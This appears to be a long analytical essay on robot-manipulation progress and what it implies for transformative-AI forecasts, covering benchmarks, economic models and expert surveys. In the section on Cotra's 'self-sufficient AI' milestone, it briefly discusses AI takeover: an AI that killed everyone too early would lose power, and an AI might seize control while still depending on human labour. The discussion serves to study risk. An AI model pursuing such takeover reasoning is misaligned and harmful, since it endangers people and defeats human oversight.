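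GPT-6 Astra came out within weeks and soon beat every specialised policy on one benchmark, though Williams notes that its lead was brief. Michael was right that such a jump was possible, but she was too cautious about humanoids, which she thought language models were a long way from operating. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61% of attempts with Artificial Analysis's simulated humanoid. Epoch AI had been even more cautious in its February review of robot autonomy, where it expected general-purpose models to help mainly with planning and keeping track of a task.

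Astra also offered a way around the shortage of robot data. A company that uses a leading general-purpose model to control a robot benefits from all the computing that went into the model, without having to find a use for that much computing in robot training.

Michael's other idea, that general-purpose models would help people train better robot models, has less support so far. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that specialised models kept improving at about their earlier pace after September. But it is too early to judge, because GEN-1.5's pretraining alone took more than eight months. A company that started using Astra to build simulators in September is unlikely to have a new robot model by November.

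### What a ninefold rise means

The pace of progress is hard to measure because robotics has many benchmarks but few that anyone keeps up to date, as It Can Think!'s *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out. Playground's Robot Intelligence Index tries to solve this by combining results from many benchmarks into one rating per policy. *RoboArena* (2025) did something similar earlier on a smaller scale, ranking seven policies from 612 head-to-head comparisons on real robots.

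As with chess ratings, only the difference between two ratings matters. If policies A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the odds that A outscores B on the same benchmark are

$$10^{(R_A-R_B)/400}$$

A policy rated 400 points above another has 10 to 1 odds of beating it, and a lead of 800 points makes the odds 100 to 1. Ratings can also be used to compare policies that never competed directly. If A beats C at 10 to 1 and C beats B at 10 to 1, the formula gives A 100 to 1 odds of beating B.

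Playground's reference policy, π0, has a rating of about 1,250. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating of 2,051 gives it odds of about 100 to 1 of beating π0. The leading policy's rating rose by about 150 points in the twelve months to August, which multiplied the odds by 2.4. It then rose by about 380 points in the three months to late November, which multiplied them by more than nine.

The ninefold rise in the odds implies that the leader would have outscored π0 about 92% of the time in August (odds of about 11 to 1) and about 99% of the time in November. It doesn't mean that robots became nine times better at anything. π0 is also a weak baseline. In three groups of trials on NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard, it succeeded in 6.4%, 1.9% and 0.5% of attempts, so a policy that succeeded one time in ten would beat it in all three. The rise is more impressive as a comparison between recent policies, because the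 November leader should outscore the August leader at odds of about nine to one.

Playground's other measure is easier to interpret. It is the share of tasks on which the top policy succeeds in at least 80% of attempts. Across the five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, this share rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% a year later and 43% by late November 2026. The measure doesn't depend on π0, but it does depend on the 80% threshold. A task whose success rate rises from 78% to 81% is added to the count, while one that rises from 10% to 75% is not. An 80% success rate would also be too low for most paid work.

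Playground offers evaluations to companies that develop robot models, so it benefits when people think that the field is moving quickly and needs measuring. This is a reason to look for other evidence, and XDOF's test on real robots supports the same conclusion. Even if both results are right about the recent past, they could be poor predictors of progress next year.

### Why did progress speed up?

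Language models usually control robots by writing code, so models that are better at coding should be better at robotics. Playground compared 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their coding scores and their robot ratings (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). This supports claim A, that AI is becoming more capable in general, because robot skill mostly rose along with a very different skill.

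The newest leaders do not fit that pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra's robotics rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points higher. Adjusting for general intelligence scores as well hardly changes these gaps. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is close to the trend. Its coding gain over its predecessor was much larger than GPT-6.2 Astra's gain over GPT-6 Astra, but its robotics rating rose by only 70 points, compared with 317 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

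Playground suggests that some developers have begun to fine-tune their models for robots, though it notes that its data can't establish the cause of the recent acceleration. If they have, much of that acceleration is weak evidence for claim A, as is progress on any skill that developers train directly. Such training would also make the pace of progress harder to predict. The first few months of training on a neglected skill may bring the easiest gains, after which progress would slow, but developers who see those gains may also spend far more on robotics.

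### Will manipulation improve like software or like driving?

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In 2025 it compared different fields and found that task length was doubling every few months in software and mathematics, but only about every 20 months for Tesla's driver-assistance software.

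A difference in doubling time compounds quickly. Suppose a robot can do ten-minute tasks today. If that length doubled every 20 months, the robot could do 80-minute tasks in five years. If it doubled every six months, the robot could do tasks of about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work.

AI is already far more advanced in software than in robot manipulation. Clark reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild a program, a task METR and Epoch AI thought would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. The strongest claims for robots that learn from one demonstration involve ten-minute tasks, with people helping after failures.

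Manipulation resembles driving in some ways and software in others. A two-hour drive is mostly repetition, so how long a car can drive itself depends on how rarely it makes a mistake. The same is true of folding 86 shirts in a row. A long programming project also requires planning, as does cooking dinner for six. General-purpose models are already good at planning, which could help robots with long and varied jobs. But it would do little to prevent physical mistakes such as dropping a glass or jamming a key, and these may well decrease at a pace closer to that of driving mistakes.

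### Extending the line

Playground's own data give very different forecasts depending on the period one chooses:

| Period | Pace of the leader's odds against π0 | Rise over the next year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to August 2026 | 2.4-fold in a year | 2.4-fold |
| The past two years | Doubling every five months | About 5-fold |
| Since September 2026 | Doubling every five weeks | About 1,350-fold |

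The fastest pace depends heavily on two models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points within eight days in November, raising the odds fivefold. Over the rest of the three months, the odds rose only about 1.8-fold. A trend fitted just before those releases would have shown progress only somewhat faster than the two-year average. If both companies had delayed their models until January, the three-month trend would have looked unremarkable, even though the models would have been just as capable.

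Playground projects results at both the fast pace and the two-year pace. On the hardest tasks of a benchmark with real robots, the best language model now finishes about one attempt in ten, and each completed task takes 30 minutes and costs $115. Within a year, at the fast pace, it would finish about nine in ten, and each completed task would take about 3 minutes and cost $12. At the two-year pace it would finish about a quarter. The fast projection assumes that an attempt still takes 3 minutes and costs about $11.50, as it does now, so the cost per completed task falls only because fewer attempts fail. A person paid $30 an hour earns $1.50 in 3 minutes, so the robot would still be too expensive for most jobs unless prices also fell.

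Longer trends can also mislead. On precision tasks, Playground measured no progress between August 2025 and August 2026. A forecaster with that year of data might reasonably have predicted another flat year, but the leader's odds on those tasks then rose 21-fold in three months. Three months of fast progress are good evidence that sudden jumps can happen, as Michael argued, but they don't help much in predicting when the next one will come.

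The two paces will be easy to tell apart by late February 2027. If the odds keep doubling every five weeks, the leader's rating will have risen by about 310 points since late November 2026, to about 2,360. At the two-year pace, it would have risen by about 70, to about 2,120. A rating near 2,360 would be much stronger evidence of lasting acceleration if several developers' models reached it and XDOF's robots were also tying more knots.

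## Could AI be transformative without capable robots?

Suppose robots improve at the slower of those two paces, and in late 2027 the best language model still finishes only about a quarter of the hardest tasks on a real robot. That would delay transformative AI only if it requires capable robots. Claim C, that a robot milestone brings transformative AI nearer, depends on the same condition. Many forecasters expect AI to automate office work and research first, and some think this alone could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

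### A third of the work

For Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett estimated what would happen if AI took over only remote work, meaning work a person can do from home with a computer and an internet connection. He had GPT-4o sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it labelled 34% of them as remote. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid about 46% of all wages.

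The two percentages are similar but measure different things. In Barnett's data, the five most important tasks are all remote in only about 13% of occupations. He suggests that Dingel and Neiman asked what work people could do from home during a pandemic, when doctors saw patients by video, whereas he asked which tasks AI might soon automate. By his figures, most jobs with remote tasks also have an important in-person part.

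Automating a third of all tasks could have a modest or an enormous effect on the economy, depending on whether the other two-thirds limit total output.

### When thinking becomes free

A simple formula shows how this works. Let $C$ be the amount of cognitive work in the economy and $P$ the amount of physical work, both starting at 1. Let output be

$$Y=\frac{1}{0.5/C+0.5/P}$$

which also starts at 1. If AI multiplies cognitive work by ten, output rises only to about 1.8. Even unlimited cognitive work raises it only to 2. If physical work also doubles, output reaches 4.

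If a job takes an hour of planning followed by an hour of lifting, instant planning would let the same people finish twice as many jobs. Each job would still take an hour, and only faster lifting could shorten it further.

The formula assumes that the two kinds of work substitute poorly for each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is higher when producers can more easily use one input in place of the other. The general version is

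$$Y=\left(0.5\,C^{\rho}+0.5\,P^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Setting $\rho=-1$ gives an elasticity of 0.5 and the simple formula above. With physical work fixed at 1, other elasticities give very different results:

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the cognitive work | With 100 times | With unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
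| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 10 | 5.3 | 47 | No limit |

Barnett uses the same kind of formula, with a 34% share for remote work, and multiplies the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000. He finds that the American economy roughly doubles with an elasticity of 0.5 and grows more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10. He thinks the larger increase is more likely.

Part of the doubling comes from people who change jobs. With remote work at a 34% share, unlimited remote work alone would raise output only about 1.5-fold (1/0.66). Barnett also assumes that half the displaced remote workers move to in-person work. If 34 workers in every 100 were remote, 17 would join the other 66. That would raise in-person work by about a quarter and output to about 1.9 times its original level.

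His evidence for a high elasticity comes partly from the pandemic. About a third of American workers moved to remote work, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may reflect people who stopped working altogether. He also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers substitute for each other. Most lie between 1 and 3, but low estimates seem more likely to be published, so the true value may be nearer 4.

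This evidence concerns much smaller changes than the one Barnett wants to predict. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the ones that people could most easily do from home, and government spending supported the economy at the same time. The elasticity could also fall as AI spreads. Software can replace a visit to a bank branch, and a video call can replace a business trip, but once firms have made these substitutions, the remaining in-person work will be jobs like fixing roofs and washing patients. The bottom rows of the table might therefore describe the first few years, while the top rows describe later ones.

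If output doubled over ten years, the economy would grow by more than 7% a year, which is extraordinary for a rich country. But a doubling falls well short of the industrial revolution, which eventually raised output per person more than tenfold in the countries that industrialised. If the elasticity is 0.5, AI would also have to increase physical work to match that.

### Research before robots

Inventions are one way to do that. A better excavator lets the same driver move more earth, so AI that speeds up research could raise $P$ without doing any physical work itself. Forecasters who expect transformative AI soon mostly base their forecasts on this route, starting with AI that speeds up AI research.

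The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), a scenario which predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over a decade than the Industrial Revolution. The group's November 2026 forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), concerns a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means AI good enough that an AI company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. All the forecasters think this will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

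Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, the evaluator that measures task lengths, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and it guesses that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues then extend several trends, including how much faster staff say AI makes them work, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has taken over, and how quickly AI is improving at "research taste", or judgment about which experiments to run. Their methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, and all the methods depend on the automation of research.

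A robot's success or failure at loading a washing machine should therefore hardly change these forecasts, except insofar as success is a sign of general ability (claim A).

The group's forecasting record is another reason to doubt the dates. In August, even in its most aggressive forecast, the group put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one it now infers from METR's report at less than 4%. The group may have been too cautious then, but a model that missed by so much in three months may miss again in either direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the pace predicted in the original scenario, and later revised that figure to about 75%.

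In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) presents another variant of the group's model, which assumes that AI improves more slowly at research tasks that people find hard to supervise, such as judging whether a good test score will lead to anything useful. This change alone moves the date for AI that beats top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. The difference between the two dates depends on how quickly AI improves at such judgment, so progress in robot manipulation would not help settle which is right.

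In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, connects the automation of AI research to the automation of AI production, which includes the chip factories, mines and power plants that AI depends on. For each, she asks when AI could make any progress without people, when it would matter more than people, and when people would only get in the way. For AI research, she expected the first milestone within a couple of years, the second a couple of years after that, and the third within another year. The resulting systems would learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data.

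If she is right about the order, capable robots will arrive partly because of advanced AI. Clumsy robots in 2026 would then be only weak evidence that transformative AI is far away.

### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar think AI's largest physical effects would come from an "industrial explosion", in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They describe it in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect the explosion to begin after AI has automated cognitive work, partly because companies have much more data on cognitive tasks. They also expect it to be slower than the growth in AI's cognitive abilities, partly because a company can run millions of copies of a trained model at once, whereas building millions of robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

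The first stage needs no new robots because AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive, that better-run firms would multiply output by about three, and that people leaving office jobs would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

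In the simple formula, ten times as much physical work and unlimited cognitive work give an output of 20. That would be a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, even though the two kinds of work substitute poorly for each other and robots still could not pick up simple objects.

The factor of three is the most doubtful part. It comes from comparing the best firms with the average firm, and the best firms may owe some of their lead to better machines or locations, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. Without that factor, physical work would rise fourfold and output eightfold. People may also refuse to work this way. But the estimate would have to be badly wrong for a very large economic change to require robots.

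Human labour still sets a limit, because there are only so many people and each can work only so fast. In the second stage, robots replace all human physical labour, including making robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial growth rate in two ways. American factories produce about $1 of value a year for every $2 of buildings and equipment, so if all of that value went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. AI management might shorten that time by a factor of two to four.

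The other method is to estimate how soon a robot would pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night as well as the best people might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost is based on robot makers using existing factories. Once they have to build new ones quickly, the doubling time rises to one or two years, though savings on engineers and managers could bring it back below a year.

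In their main text, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, but their final estimate in the appendix is "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate, with the number of robots doubling one to five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose that takes three doublings. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The world would then have 512 times as many robots after a little over five years. If the first three take three years each, the same growth takes almost 16 years.

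In the final stage, tiny machines build things at the molecular scale. Davidson and Hadshar think complex machines at their fastest might eventually double their numbers in days or weeks, partly because fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. They also made a rough calculation from how much costs have fallen in other industries as production grew, which gave doubling times of less than a day before the earth ran out of room for more robots.

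Industry could expand greatly even if robots could not do every task. If people still had to do 1% of the work of building each robot, the people who now do all of it could support a hundred times as much production before labour ran short again. At 5%, they could support twenty times as much. Growth far beyond what human workers could achieve therefore requires robots that can manipulate objects, but robots could bring about much of that growth while still failing at the most awkward tasks.

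### What intelligence can't do by itself

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* disputes the assumption, found in many stories about fast AI progress, that a superintelligent system would simply solve robotics. It argues that much of the work consists of physical experiments. Researchers can test a change to a language model inside a computer, but to test a change to a robot they eventually have to run the robot, which is slower and costs more.

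Hardware is the larger obstacle. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while the article gives a limit of 9 kilograms for a NASA robot hand and 4 for a well-known commercial one. ARIA, a British research agency, funds work on electronic skin, artificial muscles and joints that need fewer gears. AI could propose materials and sensor layouts for these, but someone would still have to test whether the skin survives a month of heavy use.

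Suppose a good robot hand requires ten rounds of design, and each round takes two months of thinking and four months of building and testing. The project takes five years. If AI makes the thinking instant, it takes three years and four months. If AI also chooses better designs and needs only five rounds, it takes 20 months. That is three times faster, but still much slower than work done entirely inside a data centre.

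A reader of the article disagreed, arguing that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control within hours, so an AI that had truly overtaken people should be able to do the same without special robotics research. π0.7's shirt-folding test gives this some support. Its human operators did well with arms they had never used for that task, which suggests that a good enough mind can do a lot with existing hardware.

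The reply applies only to tasks that existing robots can physically do, not to those where a gripper is too wide for a sleeve or a motor wears out after a week. The share of the economy's physical work that existing robots could do is unknown, and it strongly affects how long the second stage would take to begin.

### AI that could survive without people

Cotra has proposed a milestone, "self-sufficient AI", that depends on physical skill by definition. As she described it in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, it consists of AI systems and the machines, factories and power plants they run on. To qualify, the AI must be able to keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into chips and put up buildings to house them.

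She chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon lose its power supply. But an AI might still take control while relying on people for physical work, so not every kind of takeover requires self-sufficiency.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%. Much of their disagreement in the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is about whether robots lack good software or good hardware.

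Cotra leans toward the view that AI limits robots more than hardware does. Companies already build humanoids by the thousand, so better AI would have bodies to control as soon as it arrived. Lee thinks the bodies are far from adequate, especially in their hands and durability. A robot that needs a factory repair every week because its elbow wears out isn't worth buying, however clever it is. He points to Starship, whose delivery robots seemed to work well six years earlier and still aren't everywhere.

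Lee also doubts that AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on unwritten knowledge about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be so profitable, and that more intelligent systems would work out the rest by trial and error.

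They are closer on a weaker milestone, in which AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks this arrangement would need far more than a few thousand people, because the work has to be done in many different places, such as at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole.

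A few missing skills would matter much more here than in the industrial explosion. If people still have to do 1% of the work, production could grow a hundredfold, but it would stop if those people died. Cotra does allow for one route that bypasses ordinary robots, in which a superintelligent system might direct laboratory research that produces small, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. She and Lee disagree about how soon that could happen, and progress with grippers offers almost no evidence about it.

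### When organisations set the pace

Something other than thinking or physical work may be the main constraint. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society is transformed. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks.

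Robots would not remove this constraint. If doctors need to follow patients for five years to see whether a cancer returns, the trial takes five years even if a robot does all the laboratory work. Kapoor and colleagues treat such obstacles as problems to work on, for instance by asking how far computer simulations could replace some tests.

They also doubt that AI can automate research as soon as the AI Futures Project expects. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Those tests predate the models released in November, so the result may be out of date.

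Narayanan makes the related argument in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that AI often has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which takes time and requires people willing to be the test subjects. Waymo's slow spread from one suburb to a handful of cities fits this argument. Some office work is changing faster, but passing a task to a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said that AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor.

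Cotra accepts that regulation and habit generally slow automation, but she doubts they would delay it within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because AI companies are already trying to automate as much of their own work as they can. If so, research and chip production could change quickly while hospitals and schools changed slowly. Kapoor and colleagues could be right about most of the economy, and transformative AI could still arrive early through the part that adapts fastest.

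Some of the disagreement is about what "transformative" means. Kapoor and colleagues call AI "transformative", but Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) classes electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use electricity as their example of the middle level of transformation, one level below Karnofsky's.

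### Which definitions require manipulation?

Whether a robot milestone supports claim C depends partly on which outcome someone has in mind:

| Outcome | Is manipulation necessary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A change on the scale of electricity | No | Automated office work might be enough |
| A transition on the scale of the industrial revolution | Probably not | Inventions and AI-directed workers could increase physical output |
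| AI that does all of scientists' work on a technology that drives such a transition | Depends on the technology | A new algorithm needs no laboratory, but a new battery does |
| AI that can do the tasks behind most jobs or over half of wages | Almost certainly | Remote jobs make up 37% of American jobs and 46% of wages |
| A transition driven by surveillance or autonomous weapons | No | Cameras and drones don't need hands |
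| Industrial growth far beyond what human workers could support | Yes | Robots must do nearly all the work of building robots |
| Self-sufficient AI | Yes, unless it uses some other technology, such as biological machines | Nobody else would be left to do repairs |

The row about jobs and wages is a close call. In the United States, AI that did all remote jobs would need only another four percentage points of wages to pass half, and driverless vehicles might close some of that gap without manipulating objects. But Karnofsky's definition covers the whole world, where farming, building and other manual work employ a larger share of people than in the United States, so this item seems to require manipulation. His longer definition as a whole does not, because meeting any one of its three items is enough.

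Manipulation can affect when AI becomes transformative even if it isn't necessary. In the earlier hypothetical example, cheaper training data cut the wait for self-expanding industry from thirty years to twenty-five. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will become transformative by another route within those twenty-five years should bring their expected date forward by about a year and a half (30% of five years). Someone waiting specifically for self-expanding industry should bring it forward by the full five years.

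## Which indicators do forecasters and researchers propose?

The research group AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers since 2016 when particular tasks will become feasible, and a few of those tasks require a robot. The oldest answers can now be compared with what happened.

### Laundry by 2022

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, describe the first survey. It had 352 respondents, all of whom had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences. Each of 32 tasks went to a random subset of them, usually 30 to 45 people. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Three tasks were physical:

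| Task | Median wait in 2016 | Implied date | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 5.6 years | Early 2022 | Robots fold reliably but seem too slow |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, using non-specialised robot hardware | 8.4 years | Late 2024 | No robot seems to have done it |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 11.8 years | Early 2028 | Robots have beaten the human record for 1,500 metres |

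The researchers seem to have got the order wrong. They expected laundry first and running last, but running now looks closest to done.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, nevertheless credits the experts surveyed in 2016 with having predicted the AI revolution, and a more formal check was also fairly favourable. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, an analysis from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, assessed all 32 tasks in February 2023. Its author judged that 10 had been achieved, while the forecasts implied about 9. The forecasts would have scored worse if every predicted date had been 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times nearer.

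The author also concluded that robotics had moved more slowly than the researchers expected, but the three physical tasks were weak evidence for this. The researchers' answers implied about a 50% chance that laundry would be feasible by early 2023, and little more than a 10% chance for each of the other two. If the three were independent, there was roughly a 40% chance (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9) that none would be feasible by then. Later evidence is stronger, because the median respondent had given laundry a 90% chance within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Even so, nobody can observe what a lab could have done if it had tried. In 2023 the author guessed that leading labs might well have managed two of four unmet tasks, including laundry, with a year of effort.

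Respondents to later surveys still expected to wait years for laundry folding, so the implied date moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which one group, of only three people, gave a median wait of five years, which implied 2024 rather than early 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who expected laundry folding within ten years. The 2025 journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the 2023 answers with those from 2022. The average wait shortened by about 0.7 years for laundry and lengthened by 0.4 years for LEGO, but both changes could easily be chance. The wait for the 5 km race shortened by about 3.5 years.

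The respondents may not have been following the news closely. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities analysis noted that the 2022 respondents put several milestones about five years away and that ChatGPT achieved some of them within months.

The 2023 survey added a harder physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a new house after a one-sentence instruction. Respondents expected AI to do this in 17 years, or about 2040, and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or about 2050. Researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026, while house wiring still looks far off.

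The dates were therefore a poor guide to physical tasks, but the tasks themselves are still useful as indicators because their wording has barely changed in ten years. A robot that folds clothes as fast as a shop assistant, for example, would meet a target that was set in advance.

### All tasks by 2047, all jobs by 2116

The surveys also asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked the same about every occupation in a separate question.

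| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

This makes little sense if one takes the questions literally. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* explains that Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, meant an occupation to count as one complicated kind of task. Machines that can do every task should then be able to do every job, so the date for all tasks should be the later of the two.

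In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought of physical manipulation when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. If that were the main reason for the very large gap between the two sets of answers, the gap would roughly measure how far experts think robots lag behind other AI.

The respondents' other answers count against this explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, they named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Someone who saw robot manipulation as the main obstacle would more likely have named plumbers or electricians. In 2016, too, the median forecast for automating AI researchers was 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied, compared with 31 to 46 years for surgeons.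 The journal version no longer mentions manipulation when it discusses the gap.

Wording and context may explain much more of the 69-year gap. Respondents considered several specific jobs before they answered the question about all occupations, and only the question about all tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Small differences like these can change the answers a lot. In the 2023 survey, the forecast for when the chance for all tasks would reach 50% was 17 years away when respondents named the year, but 34 years away when it was inferred from the probabilities they gave for particular years. The gap is therefore not a usable estimate of how long robots will take to catch up.

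### The model car

The public forecasting site Metaculus has a question about general AI whose criteria require a robot. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on a broad set of exam questions, solve job-interview programming problems, and assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions. A weaker question on the site uses easier tests of conversation, language, school mathematics and a video game, none of which requires a robot.

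Grace and colleagues cite a Metaculus median forecast that moved from 2039, when made in 2023, to 2031, when made in 2025. This is probably for the question that includes the model car, since forecasters have generally expected the weaker version to resolve several years sooner. The 2025 forecast predates GPT-6 Astra's first tests with robot arms, so forecasters may well have changed the date since.

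Adding the model car test can only make the date later, because the system has to pass every test. Suppose there is a 90% chance that some system will pass the three desk tests by 2030, and a 40% chance that one will assemble the car by then. The chance of both is at most 40%, and 36% if the two are independent. The combined forecast then depends almost entirely on the model car, though it looks like a forecast about general intelligence. Someone who uses it to plan for the automation of office work could start preparing years too late.

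The car clause adds information about claim A, that AI is becoming more capable in general. The rules require a unified system, so a developer can't attach a specialised car-building robot to a chatbot. If a general-purpose model assembled the car without training on similar kits, that would show that its abilities extend to precise physical work, where GPT-6 Astra is weakest. One assembled car would be weak evidence for claim B, that machines will soon take over particular manual work, because manufacturers also need to know how often the robot fails and what each car costs.

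A definition of general AI that leaves out physical work can still produce a late forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines general AI as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gives this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050. Once the 20% chance that it doesn't is included, the overall probability reaches 50% around 2057. That is ten years later than the 2023 survey's date for all tasks, including physical ones. The two forecasts come from different people answering different questions, and these differences evidently affect the date more than whether physical tasks are included.

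A forecasting site could measure the effect of the physical clause by asking the same people for separate dates for the desk tests, the car, and both together. If the car forecast moved whenever the desk-test forecast did, that would also show that forecasters expect the two abilities to have a common cause.

### Milestones that many others depend on

The tasks in these surveys are a mixture of things that seemed interesting and easy to describe. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone propose a more systematic way to choose tasks. A canary for AI is a milestone that would give early warning of a larger change, as canaries once warned coal miners of poisonous gas.

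The method starts with the outcome people want to be warned about. Experts from several fields then list the milestones they think AI would have to reach before that outcome. They draw a causal map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would help bring about the second. Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows. Reaching one of these should make several other advances more likely, so it deserves more attention than a milestone with no outgoing arrows.

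Cremer and Whittlestone looked for milestones that could warn of high-level machine intelligence. Two that stood out were flexible memory, which stores information in a form that a system can reuse and update, and symbol-like representations, which let a system handle abstract concepts separately from particular examples. Both describe how a system works internally rather than what it can do, so people would have to agree on a test for each before using them as warnings.

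A small hypothetical map shows how the method might work for robots. Its outcome is a factory where robots do nearly all the work of building robots.

| Milestone | What it would help with | Outgoing arrows |
|---|---|---|
| A robot reliably notices that it has failed | Retrying, working unattended, learning from practice, repairing machines | 4 |
| A robot judges contact forces well | Inserting parts, driving screws, handling fragile objects | 3 |
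| A robot folds any garment | Making beds | 1 |
| A robot runs 100 metres in under nine seconds | Nothing else on this map | 0 |

A robot's ability to notice when it has failed at a task would be an early warning sign of progress toward transformative AI, even though a video of it would be dull. Sprinting isn't treated as a step toward factory work, because that work doesn't require robots to run fast.

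The count depends on how finely the experts divide the milestones. If they split "inserting parts" into plugs, keys and tubes, judging contact forces would have five arrows and become the canary, although nothing about robots would have changed. The experts could reduce this problem by weighting each arrow, for example by how many months of work they think the first milestone would save on the second.

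A worse problem is that the arrows in a causal map can be wrong. Holson's household challenges relied on such a map, though he never drew one. Physical Intelligence's robots showed that two of its arrows were wrong when they spread peanut butter without force feedback and used keys without many-fingered hands. If Holson had used better touch sensors as his canary, he would have had no warning of these results.

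This is a reason to test the map. For each milestone, experts could write down what they expect to improve within a year of reaching it, and by how much. If a milestone is reached and the expected improvements don't follow, they should remove that milestone's arrows from the map.

### Levels of autonomy

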